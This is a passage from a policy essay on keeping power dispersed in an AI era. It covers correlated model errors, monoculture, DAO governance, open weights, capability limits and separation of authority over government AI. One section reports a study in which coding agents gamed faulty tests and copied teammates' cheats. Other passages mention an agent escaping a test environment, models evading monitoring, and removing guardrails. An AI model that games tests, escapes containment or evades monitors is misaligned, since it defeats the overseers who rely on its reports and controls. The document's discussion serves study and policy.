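Here *n* is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average of *n* equally reliable estimates has (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* times the variance of a single estimate, while the average of *N* independent ones has 1/*N* times that variance. Setting the two equal and solving for *N* gives the formula for the effective number.

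With 50 agencies and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of agencies is 50/25.5, or about two. Adding 450 more would still give about two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Cutting the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective number for the original 50 to about 8.5.

Even two may be an overestimate when the danger is that every agency fails at once. Suppose each agency has a 5% chance of approving a disastrous pesticide, and that they all follow one shared judgement half the time and judge independently the other half, which makes the correlation 0.5. All 50 will then approve it together about 2.5% of the time, whereas two independent agencies would both approve it only 0.25% of the time. The 50 agencies therefore protect against total failure about as well as 1.2 independent ones would. A different pattern of shared errors could make total failure less likely at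 the same correlation, so it helps to know why the agencies share errors as well as how strongly those errors correlate.

### Algorithmic monoculture

People worried about many institutions relying on one algorithm before today's AI models existed. They usually feared an unexpected shock, like a disease that wipes out the harvest in a region planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock, and even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

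In a simplified version of their model, two firms each hire one person from a very large pool containing one star. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the star first 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. An algorithm that both firms can use ranks the star first 70% of the time. The firms hire in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

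If both firms rely on their recruiters, there's a 75% chance that one of them hires the star. If both use the algorithm, the chance is only 70%, because when the algorithm misses the star, both firms do. (A star it misses is very unlikely to be second on such a long list.) Yet neither firm will want to switch back alone, since that would lower its own chance of getting the star from 35% to 32.5%. If both switched back, each would have a 37.5% chance. The chance that one of them hires the star is highest, at 85%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other its recruiter.

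*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that the damage is limited in a closely related model, where firms' selfish choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total. This is somewhat reassuring about average quality, but a safeguard that lost half its value would still be poor.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan reject the common complaint that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same whichever algorithm firms use. They accept that separate algorithms can pool more information, but point out that firms could combine them all into one shared "ensemble" that would do at least as well. However, the two aren't sure anyone could build it in practice.

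This defence is stronger for hiring than for safety. Employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, so a person they all reject leaves a place for someone else. Safety warnings have no fixed number, so if 50 inspectors all miss the same crack in a bridge, no other warning makes up for it. An ensemble might find the crack more often, but somebody would have to run it, and whoever captured it would control every inspector's verdict.

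### How alike AI models' errors are

Using models from different companies provides less independence than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

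They also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

Later work allows a direct estimate of the effective number. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open-weight models make rough numerical estimates. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared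 forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

| Source | AI answers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21, some from the same model family | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30, from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30, from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3, from different models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

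(The last effective number applies Kish's formula to the published correlation.)

Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar quality would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate between agents removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left their shared error unchanged.

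People share errors too, partly because some questions are hard or ambiguous for everyone. In Kohli's data, ten human answers were equivalent to between four and six independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A country that replaces human judgement with several AI models may therefore lose much of the independence among its judgements, though that independence was only partial to begin with.

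Most of these tests used small or older models and gave every model the same question, whereas real institutions add their own data, staff and procedures. Rewording the question made almost no difference in Kohli's tests, so a new prompt alone probably isn't enough to make the errors differ. A hospital with its own patient records might well err differently from its neighbour, but these studies don't measure how much local information reduces the correlation between errors.

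### Cheating that spreads from one agent to another

Centres can also start out independent and become alike by watching each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. About 20,000 agents took part in 17 experiments, and most used GPT-5.6 Luna.

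Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Rejecting cheats reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the team's records cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

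Warnings worked far better before the system had approved the cheat. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet ruled on the cheat, but 82% did so if the system had already accepted it. This suggests that a centre's objections should reach the others before any official approval does.

The results may overstate how easily bad behaviour spreads. Every honest program failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat showed other agents how to pass it, as well as setting a bad example. All the tasks involved programming, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

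Using different models could also limit the spread of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had passed. This result covers only one model, however, and Vaid mentions other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Contagion is a difficult problem for polycentric systems because their centres, by definition, take one another into account. European states benefited from copying one another's successes, but agents that copy whatever passes inspection can spread failures just as quickly. Centres meant to check the same decision should therefore reach their own verdicts before seeing anyone else's.

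### Concentrated votes in decentralized organizations

Power can also become concentrated among a few people in an organization whose rules are open to everyone. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) are online bodies that make decisions through software on a blockchain, and many run financial services. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, explain that members usually get one vote per token they hold and can often delegate their votes.

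*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%. A decision also needs a quorum, or minimum turnout. In about two-thirds of the DAOs whose quorum the researchers could determine, one delegate could meet it alone.

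These figures show that a few delegates could dominate, but they don't show that any do. Delegates with enough votes to meet a quorum may still lose, and large delegates may oppose one another or faithfully represent the people who chose them. Concentration also varies between services. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) reports that it took 16 delegates to form a majority at the trading service Uniswap and 13 at the lending service Compound, but only one at the naming service ENS.

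The rules may be part of the cause. Pahari (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, argues that delegation, and rules that make members register or lock up their tokens, tend to concentrate votes, although designers introduced these features to improve security or participation. Token holders can usually leave easily, by withdrawing a delegated vote or selling their tokens, but that does little good if few members are paying attention. Balietti and colleagues list low participation among these organizations' main problems.

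Hidden identities make independence hard to check. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, examines four organizations using data from 2022 and 2023. The 100 largest holders had over 80% of the voting tokens, though some of these holders were exchanges that may have held tokens for customers. The researchers couldn't identify about a third of the top voters. Complexity Science Hub's *Who Really Calls the Shots in Crypto Decision-Making?* describes "inner circles" of contributors with unusual influence, and signs that one party sometimes controlled even a large organization.

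The same people may also hold votes in several organizations. If one voter controlled ten organizations, they might act as a single centre despite being formally separate. *Concentration in governance control across decentralized finance protocols* (Eisermann, Campajola and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for accounts that hold voting tokens in more than one organization.

### Signs to monitor

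Anyone relying on dispersed power can watch for four signs that it is weakening.

Switching costs show whether people can still leave a centre or supplier. They include the time and money needed to leave and what people lose by going. A contract may promise an easy exit that nobody has tried, so an institution could move one minor service to a rival each year and record any problems. It should also check how quickly the old supplier replaces a lost customer. If that takes only a week, threatening to leave will put little pressure on the supplier.

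Shared suppliers are an early sign that centres may make the same mistakes. Suppose 50 hospitals use AI to set treatment priorities, with 30 relying on one model, 15 on a second and 5 on a third. If hospitals with the same model always err together and those with different models err independently, the effective number of independent hospitals is 1/(0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), or about 2.2. The true number could be higher if doctors often overrule the AI, or lower if the three models have similar flaws. The count should also include suppliers of cloud services, data and chips, because three models that run in one data centre can all fail in the same power cut.

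Correlated decisions are the most direct evidence on whether centres still check one another, but simple agreement is a misleading measure of correlation. Fifty excellent hospitals will agree on most cases because they are right. It is better to send every centre the same cases with known answers, collect the responses before the centres can confer, and see whether they make the same errors. In Kohli's data, the estimated effective number became stable after about 200 cases. The test should include unusual situations, since centres that differ on routine work may still make the same errors in a crisis.

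Actual refusals show whether a centre will use its power to say no. A court or agency that has refused nothing for ten years may have received only reasonable requests, or it may approve whatever arrives. Inspectors can find out which by slipping in a few clearly harmful proposals, with a safeguard to stop them from taking effect. They should also find out what happened to the last official who refused a real proposal, because that official's colleagues will know, and it may affect whether they refuse one themselves.

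## Choosing how widely to spread AI capability

When formally separate centres of power all rely on the same few AI models, one remedy is to give them more models to choose from and more ways to run them. But a policy that stops one company from dominating everyone may also help terrorists.

AI depends on several layers: chips and data centres, data, training runs, trained weights, and the applications people use. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center published *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, which maps alternatives at each layer. It draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, and on nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. Vance-Law and Bligen found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but working systems exist everywhere else. They also found that the alternatives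 don't depend on matching the frontier.

This is good evidence that people can build such systems, but weaker evidence that the systems will reduce anyone's power. A system can work well with few users, and the builders wrote the map's three case studies themselves.

### Chips and data centres

Hardware is the hardest layer to spread, partly because Nvidia dominates specialized chips and data centres are becoming more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4. In *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), the political scientist Stanger puts this year's spending on new infrastructure at about $700 billion.

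A government can build a public data centre and share its computing time among universities, towns and small firms. This makes them less dependent on a few cloud companies, but the data centre will probably run on chips from the same supplier those companies use.

Another option is to run AI at home. Stanger describes a laptop chip, announced in May, that can run a model with 120 billion parameters, so people can use a fairly strong model without sending their questions to anybody's data centre. But Nvidia is one of the two companies behind the chip, and an AI agent on a personal machine may still follow permissions that its vendor wrote and can change. Entrepreneur's *Why We Must Break Big Tech’s Stranglehold on Machine Intelligence* calls for public support for open chip manufacturing, which would at least address the bottleneck in chipmaking. A new chip industry would take many years to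 build, so it's safer to judge the other options assuming that chipmaking stays concentrated.

### One frontier project or several

Frontier training could also become more concentrated by design. A joint project would put the leading developers' researchers, chips and models under one organization, probably run by one or more governments.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for spreading AI capability widely, but it gives reasons why people think concentrating it is safer. Having many developers, they argue, could spread the means for biological or cyber attacks that threaten civilization. Any developer might attempt a takeover, so the danger would never end. Rivals can also get stuck in situations where each acts sensibly but all end up worse off. Finally, the United States could use its current lead, which may not last, to secure Enlightenment values worldwide.

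The case for a single project is strongest when a mistake by any one developer could be catastrophic. One organization has one set of models to guard, can share a safety discovery with all its staff at once, and can stop for six months without handing the lead to a domestic rival. A company with competitors loses ground when it pauses. OpenAI suspended training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and said that this came "at a real competitive cost".

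The essay lists more dangers in concentrating AI development in a single project than in spreading it out. A single project could lock in values that much of the world rejects. It could stagnate, as large institutions often do, and the contest for its top job would favour ruthless people. Spies and extortionists would have one very attractive target. The project would probably put fewer resources into looking for flaws than a whole industry would, making it easier for a deceptive AI to go unnoticed. Rival states might attack before the project was finished if they thought its success would leave them powerless.

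The essay doesn't estimate how likely any of these dangers are, and claims only that dispersed scenarios deserve more attention. Some of the dangers apply to both arrangements. For example, a foreign government might fear a dominant American company almost as much as a dominant American state project.

If each developer has an independent 10% chance of a disastrous leak and a 10% chance of capture by a would-be dictator, going from one developer to three raises the chance of at least one leak from 10% to 27% but cuts the chance that all are captured from 10% to 0.1%. Which change matters more depends on whether one leak would be worse than one dictator who still had rivals.

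A national project would also combine a head of government with the country's AI capability, the partnership that nonplus ranked among the most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. And it would not end the race with other countries. An international project could end that race, but governments that trusted each other enough to merge their projects could probably keep them separate and agree on inspections instead.

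One reason to keep several developers for now is that they can merge later if the danger grows, whereas splitting up a single project would require the cooperation of whoever controlled it. Keeping them separate duplicates some spending on training, and each developer remains centralized internally. The case for a joint project would be much stronger if one leak could kill millions and inspections of separate laboratories kept failing.

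### Open-weight models

Washington could make Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, but nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

How much this protects people depends partly on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before December 3 a public closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. The overall leader, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in early November.

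Other measures give similar or longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general capability index between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay for hacking skills, a result that Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates to October 16. All these figures compare publicly available models. The lag behind developers' private models may be longer, and that is the relevant gap for anyone worried about a company secretly using its best AI.

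People do use open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, though OpenRouter handles only a fraction of AI use. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also judge that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

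Running a model is harder than downloading it. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint was infrastructure cost. On a widely used index, the best model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the overall leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

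Releasing a model's weights also leaves much about its training data undisclosed. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Users can therefore alter these models but can't easily find out what data they were trained on.

People who use open models also rely on a few developers for the next version. Seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's top ten came from China. If those developers stopped publishing, people could keep the models they had, but those models would fall further behind each month. If a thousand town councils adopt the same free model, its maker doesn't control how they use it, but the model's mistakes still affect all of them.

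### Training over many sites

Training a large model normally requires thousands of chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange results. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters of two bytes each. A full update is 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. If each training step takes 10 seconds and distant sites exchange a full update after every step, the sites spend 94% of their time waiting.

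If each site instead trains its own copy for 500 steps before they all average their results, the waiting falls to about 3%. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. Organizers also have to deal with sites that drop out, run slowly or send false updates.

Training a model across many sites reduces the need for one enormous data centre, so universities or small companies could pool hardware that none could afford alone. It doesn't reduce the total number of chips needed much, if at all. It also doesn't necessarily spread authority, because one company can own every site or make every decision about the model. If many small sites can do the work of one large one, inspectors will find it harder to notice a dangerous training run.

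Spreading the training can also keep data under local control. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a method from the computer scientist Andrew Trask in which a model's owner encrypts the model and sends it to, for example, a hospital. The hospital trains the model on its own patient records and returns it. The owner then decrypts it, re-encrypts it with a new key and sends it to the next hospital. The owner never receives the records, and the hospitals can't steal the model.

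Whoever holds the key still decides what happens to the finished model. Five organizations could each hold part of the key, so that three had to agree before anyone could unlock the model. The essay accepts that this kind of encryption isn't yet practical for large-scale AI, and suggests starting where privacy law rules out ordinary methods. Vance-Law and Bligen found that frontier-scale training remains concentrated, which suggests that spreading training over many sites is, for now, a way to build useful smaller models.

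### Public and cooperative models

Public bodies can train models for purposes that companies neglect. Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. In New Zealand, a Māori broadcaster builds speech models under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. The Māori language has almost no commercial market, so a large company would probably have taken a long time to serve its speakers well.

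Stanger proposes a network of local AI systems run by libraries, unions, tribal nations and similar bodies. A county historical society, for instance, might run a system that answers questions from local deeds and newspapers, cites the folder where each document is stored, and records residents' corrections. The system would have a fixed limit on computing power and shut down after three years unless the society's board voted to renew it.

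Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1–1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each, and that the full national version would cost $50–75 billion over five years. The full version's annual cost of $10–15 billion is roughly 2% of what the largest cloud companies spend on infrastructure each year, but it is still a lot to spend on systems that people might ignore in favour of a better commercial one.

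Such models can reduce dependence on companies for everyday uses, especially where local records matter more than raw ability. They can also give a group a say in how its data is used to train a model. They don't give the public control over the strongest models. An essay quoted in *The concentration of power in AI labs* concedes this, but argues that many institutions using AI can still create "countervailing power", because the laboratories have to satisfy all of them instead of capturing one regulator. This works only if the institutions can switch to another provider.

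Public ownership carries its own risk of capture. A government that pays for a national model can pressure its builders to leave out embarrassing facts, or it can give computing time to its friends. Local boards and fixed expiry dates make this harder, but a ministry can still interfere with a library that runs on its servers.

### Making it easier to switch

Competition policy mostly affects applications, where people become dependent on one provider. After months of use, an AI assistant may hold information about a person's projects, preferences and past corrections. Stanger wants people to be able to take this information to a rival, as they can keep a phone number when they change carriers. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' game, shorter lock-ins made leaders more afraid of losing members, and portability rules would likewise make AI providers more afraid of losing users.

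Some context, such as a chat history, is easy to move because it is text that a new assistant can read. But if the old provider has adjusted its model's weights to suit the customer, those changes will be useless to a differently built model, and the customer will have to repeat the training on the new one. Easy export is a security risk, since anyone who breaks into an account can take years of private conversation at once.

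Interoperability means that different companies' systems work together. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires it of the largest "gatekeeper" platforms, as Entrepreneur notes, though legislators wrote the law mainly for services such as app stores and messaging. Organizations can achieve some interoperability themselves. *Sovereign AI* recommends being able to switch between cloud companies and keeping an open-weight model as a fallback, and describes a tool that gives programmers one interface to many models. Keeping the fallback ready takes staff time, and it may fail when needed if the organization never tests it.

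These rules are among the cheapest options and carry little risk of catastrophe. They can't help much if every provider offers a similar model or buys from the same chipmaker. Stronger competition for customers could also increase the pressure to release models early.

### When one misuse harms everyone

Wide access is dangerous because a single failure can harm everyone. Companies that run models on their own computers can refuse harmful requests and ban the users who make them, but they don't have this control over open-weight models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that users can remove the guardrails from open-weight models, and that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best of these models only four to seven months behind closed models in hacking ability.

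One reply is staged access, as when Anthropic offered its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners in April 2026 instead of releasing it publicly. The delay gives trusted people time to prepare, but it lasts only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Stanger accepts that the restriction may have been responsible but objects that one private firm made the decision alone.

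How defenders use the delay is therefore crucial. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how frontier AI found critical flaws in core internet software, which their finders disclosed in October as part of an urgent effort to improve security. Suppose AI has found 1,000 serious flaws and programmers can fix 150 a month. A six-month head start leaves 100 unfixed by the time attackers have similar AI, and a three-month head start leaves 550. Attackers may need only one flaw, but it is harder to find one when fewer remain, and defenders can fix the most dangerous flaws first.

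This reply works much better for software than for biology. A company can send a security fix to a million computers overnight, though their owners still have to install it, but nobody can supply a vaccine against a new pathogen that quickly. Better air filtration and disease monitoring would help against many pathogens at once, but installing them across a country takes far longer than the present lag between closed and open models.

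Verifying users is another way to keep most AI open. Stanger compares it to a driving licence. Everyone could still use AI for ordinary purposes, but people would have to prove who and where they are to use the most dangerous capabilities. Verification deters people who fear being traced, and it helps investigators afterwards. It can't reveal what a person intends, and it fails once someone can download an equivalent model and run it privately.

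The case for open weights is strong where misuse does limited damage or defenders can respond quickly, and weak where a single successful attack could kill millions. Since nobody can recall published weights, developers should test before release whether a model could help someone carry out such an attack, including with its guardrails removed.

### Safety and liberty

Withholding AI from the public could also become a habit. In *All Watched Over*, published in July 2026, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, compares today's AI with the giant IBM machines of the 1960s. Hobbyists in California hoped to make computing a tool of liberation. That required small, cheap machines, and the personal computer followed. AI, however, is moving towards bigger and more expensive systems. Barak worries that power could end up with the few who can afford them, or with the AI itself, but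 denies that this is inevitable. Greater intelligence may require more computing power, but people can still decide who benefits and who is in charge.

Barak argues that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", rejecting the view that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a government, a careful company or a well-meaning AI to control. Barak says governments have often used threats to justify taking away freedom, and that some of the threats were real, such as Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period and the terrorists the National Security Agency faced. Barak thinks the loss of liberty still wasn't worth it, and that an attempt to remove every risk from AI would fail and take away people's freedom.

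Screening out dangerous users can also exclude many harmless ones. Suppose a million people want access to a powerful model and ten of them are dangerous. A check that correctly judges 99% of people in each group will stop nearly all of the ten, but it will also turn away about 10,000 harmless people. Excluding that many people would be clearly unjustified if the aim were to prevent fraud, but it might be justified for a narrow capability that could start a pandemic.

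Barak's historical examples are less helpful in the pandemic case. A country can miss a few spies and survive, so it can learn from experience how much surveillance is too much. It may not get a second chance with an engineered pathogen. The argument does reasonably require anyone proposing a restriction to show that the danger is real and that the restriction reduces it. Barak also favours safeguards, and asks people to judge both the risks and the methods by evidence. Barak doesn't say how much risk would justify withholding a capability, which is the hardest part of the question.

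Barak points out that revolutions that promise freedom later have often produced authoritarian regimes. The same concern applies to a temporary single project that centralizes AI now in order to share it later, because it would depend on its leaders giving up power when nobody could make them.

### Racing and shared limits

Even if no user misused AI, several developers might make it dangerous by rushing. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each would lose 200 in a disaster, whoever caused it. If both test their models properly, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2%, so each can expect 50 − 4 = 46. If only one skips the tests, it wins for certain but the risk rises to 12%, so it can expect 100 − 24 = 76 and the careful company can expect −24. If both skip them, the risk is 20% and each can expect 50 − 40 = 10.

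Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, although both would prefer the 46 they get if both test to the 10 they get if both skip. A merger would solve the problem between these two companies, but so would a fine of more than 34 for skipping the tests. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 68.

OpenAI made a similar proposal in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported the first version, from Jakub Pachocki, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* acknowledged that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power" but called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate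 safeguards before passing each limit.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and "pretraining loss" is its logarithm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

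Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed shared measures but saw three drawbacks in this one, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A Chinese account, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

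The measure is also easy to game. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could have any level of capability. Kaplan also worries that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

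Ivanov used 19 open-weight models to estimate how much a limit on perplexity could slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, the models improved by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. At that rate, a two-year freeze on perplexity would still allow a gain of about 14 points, well over the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if the result also holds for closed models, which is far from certain. Halving the pace might still be very useful if safety research did not slow as well.

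Kaplan would also track the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, though a model that is good at evading monitoring may also be good at hiding that ability.

A better yardstick would not fill the larger gap in the proposal. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. With no stated penalty, the fine in the example is zero, and both companies skip the tests. Companies that care about their reputations might hold back for a while, but they are most likely to break a promise when the lead is most valuable. Laws could supply the missing inspections and penalties. In 2023, OpenAI itself wrote that governance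 of the most powerful systems needed strong public oversight.

A limit that applies only to the leaders would let everyone else catch up. If open-weight developers are four months behind and don't accept it, they could reach the limit about four months after the leaders stop there, then pass it. This would reduce concentration but use up the head start that staged access and defensive work depend on. A limit meant to prevent catastrophe therefore has to cover every developer able to reach it, including those that publish their weights.

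### Matching the options to the dangers

The best combination for now is probably several frontier developers under limits that outsiders can check, open weights for models that pass safety tests for mass-casualty misuse, and portability rules for everybody. Public models are worth paying for where a community has data or needs that companies neglect. These measures would do little to reduce concentration in chipmaking.

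| Option | Concentration it addresses | Hazard it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Several frontier developers | One organization's control of the strongest models | Racing, and more places from which a dangerous model could leak |
| One joint public project | Private control of frontier training | Capture or failure of the only project |
| Open-weight models | Developers' power to decide who uses a model and on what terms | Misuse that nobody can switch off, and the same flaw in many places |
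| Public or cooperative compute and models | Dependence on commercial clouds and commercial priorities | Political favouritism, or money spent on systems few people use |
| Training over many sites | Dependence on one huge data centre or one central store of data | Dangerous training runs that inspectors can't find |
| AI on personal machines | Dependence on cloud companies to run models | Private misuse, and agents that still answer to their vendor |
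| Interoperability and portability rules | Lock-in to one provider's applications | Theft of personal data, and more pressure to release early |
| Shared capability limits | One developer's chance to build an overwhelming lead | Evasion, or a pact that protects the companies that wrote it |

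## Dividing authority over AI systems and their use

For the most part, only governments may tap a phone, stop a pension or fly an armed drone, so even with several AI developers, it matters how governments divide authority over using AI for each. The powers to direct an AI system, inspect it, overrule its decisions and stop it are worth separating. Suppose a tax agency uses AI to choose whom to investigate. If its director holds all four powers, the director can aim the system at journalists without anybody's help. If outside auditors can read the records and a court can cancel an investigation, the director has to fool or win over both.

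### Approval by several people

In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that their refusal probably prevented something much worse, and suggests ways to keep such a check when AI does the work of soldiers and officials. For autonomous weapons, these include requiring several people to authorize an operation, capping the force that one person can command, and designing the weapons to work only in certain places. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

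How many approvals to require depends on how urgent the use is. Suppose three officials judge requests to use a surveillance system, and each independently approves 10% of unlawful requests and 95% of lawful ones. If all three must agree, only 0.1% of unlawful requests are approved, but 14% of lawful ones are rejected. If any two are enough, 2.8% of unlawful requests are approved and fewer than 1% of lawful ones are rejected. Requiring two approvals may be better for finding a kidnapped child, while requiring all three may be better for any use that kills people.

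The arithmetic holds only if the approvers are free to say no. A president who can dismiss all three can replace whoever refuses, so different bodies should appoint them, and an empty post should count as a refusal. A leader could also avoid the approval rule by declaring an emergency, or by splitting one large operation into ten small ones that each fall below the threshold. A monthly limit on total use would deal with the splitting. An AI company could apply the same rule before anyone changes what a frontier model will refuse to do, as long as the chief executive can't fire every approver.

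Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that checks which normally work independently would weaken together if an AI were far more capable than its overseers, because every check depends on people being able to judge what the AI is doing. For example, three officials who all rely on the AI's own summary of an operation provide little more oversight than one official would.

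### AI that obeys the law over the officeholder

Another option is to build the refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The paper contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would be bad for their boss.

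In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a "person" under that law and the state may be immune. The AI would also lack the fear of punishment that restrains human officials.

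O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agencies to show that an AI follows the law before they put it in such a role. Congress could reinforce this by voiding any official action taken by an AI that hadn't passed the test. They consider central parts of constitutional and criminal law most important, but they don't expect perfect obedience to every law and think an AI should sometimes be able to take an action whose legality is uncertain.

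The hard part is deciding whose interpretation of the law an AI should follow. An AI that relied on its own reading might reach very strange conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, ignoring the chance that a judge takes a bribe or the president grants a pardon. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI to disregard them. If Congress couldn't, a president might get around the safeguard by issuing a new interpretation.

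Courts could become too powerful as well. If every government AI followed the latest ruling, one district judge could change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

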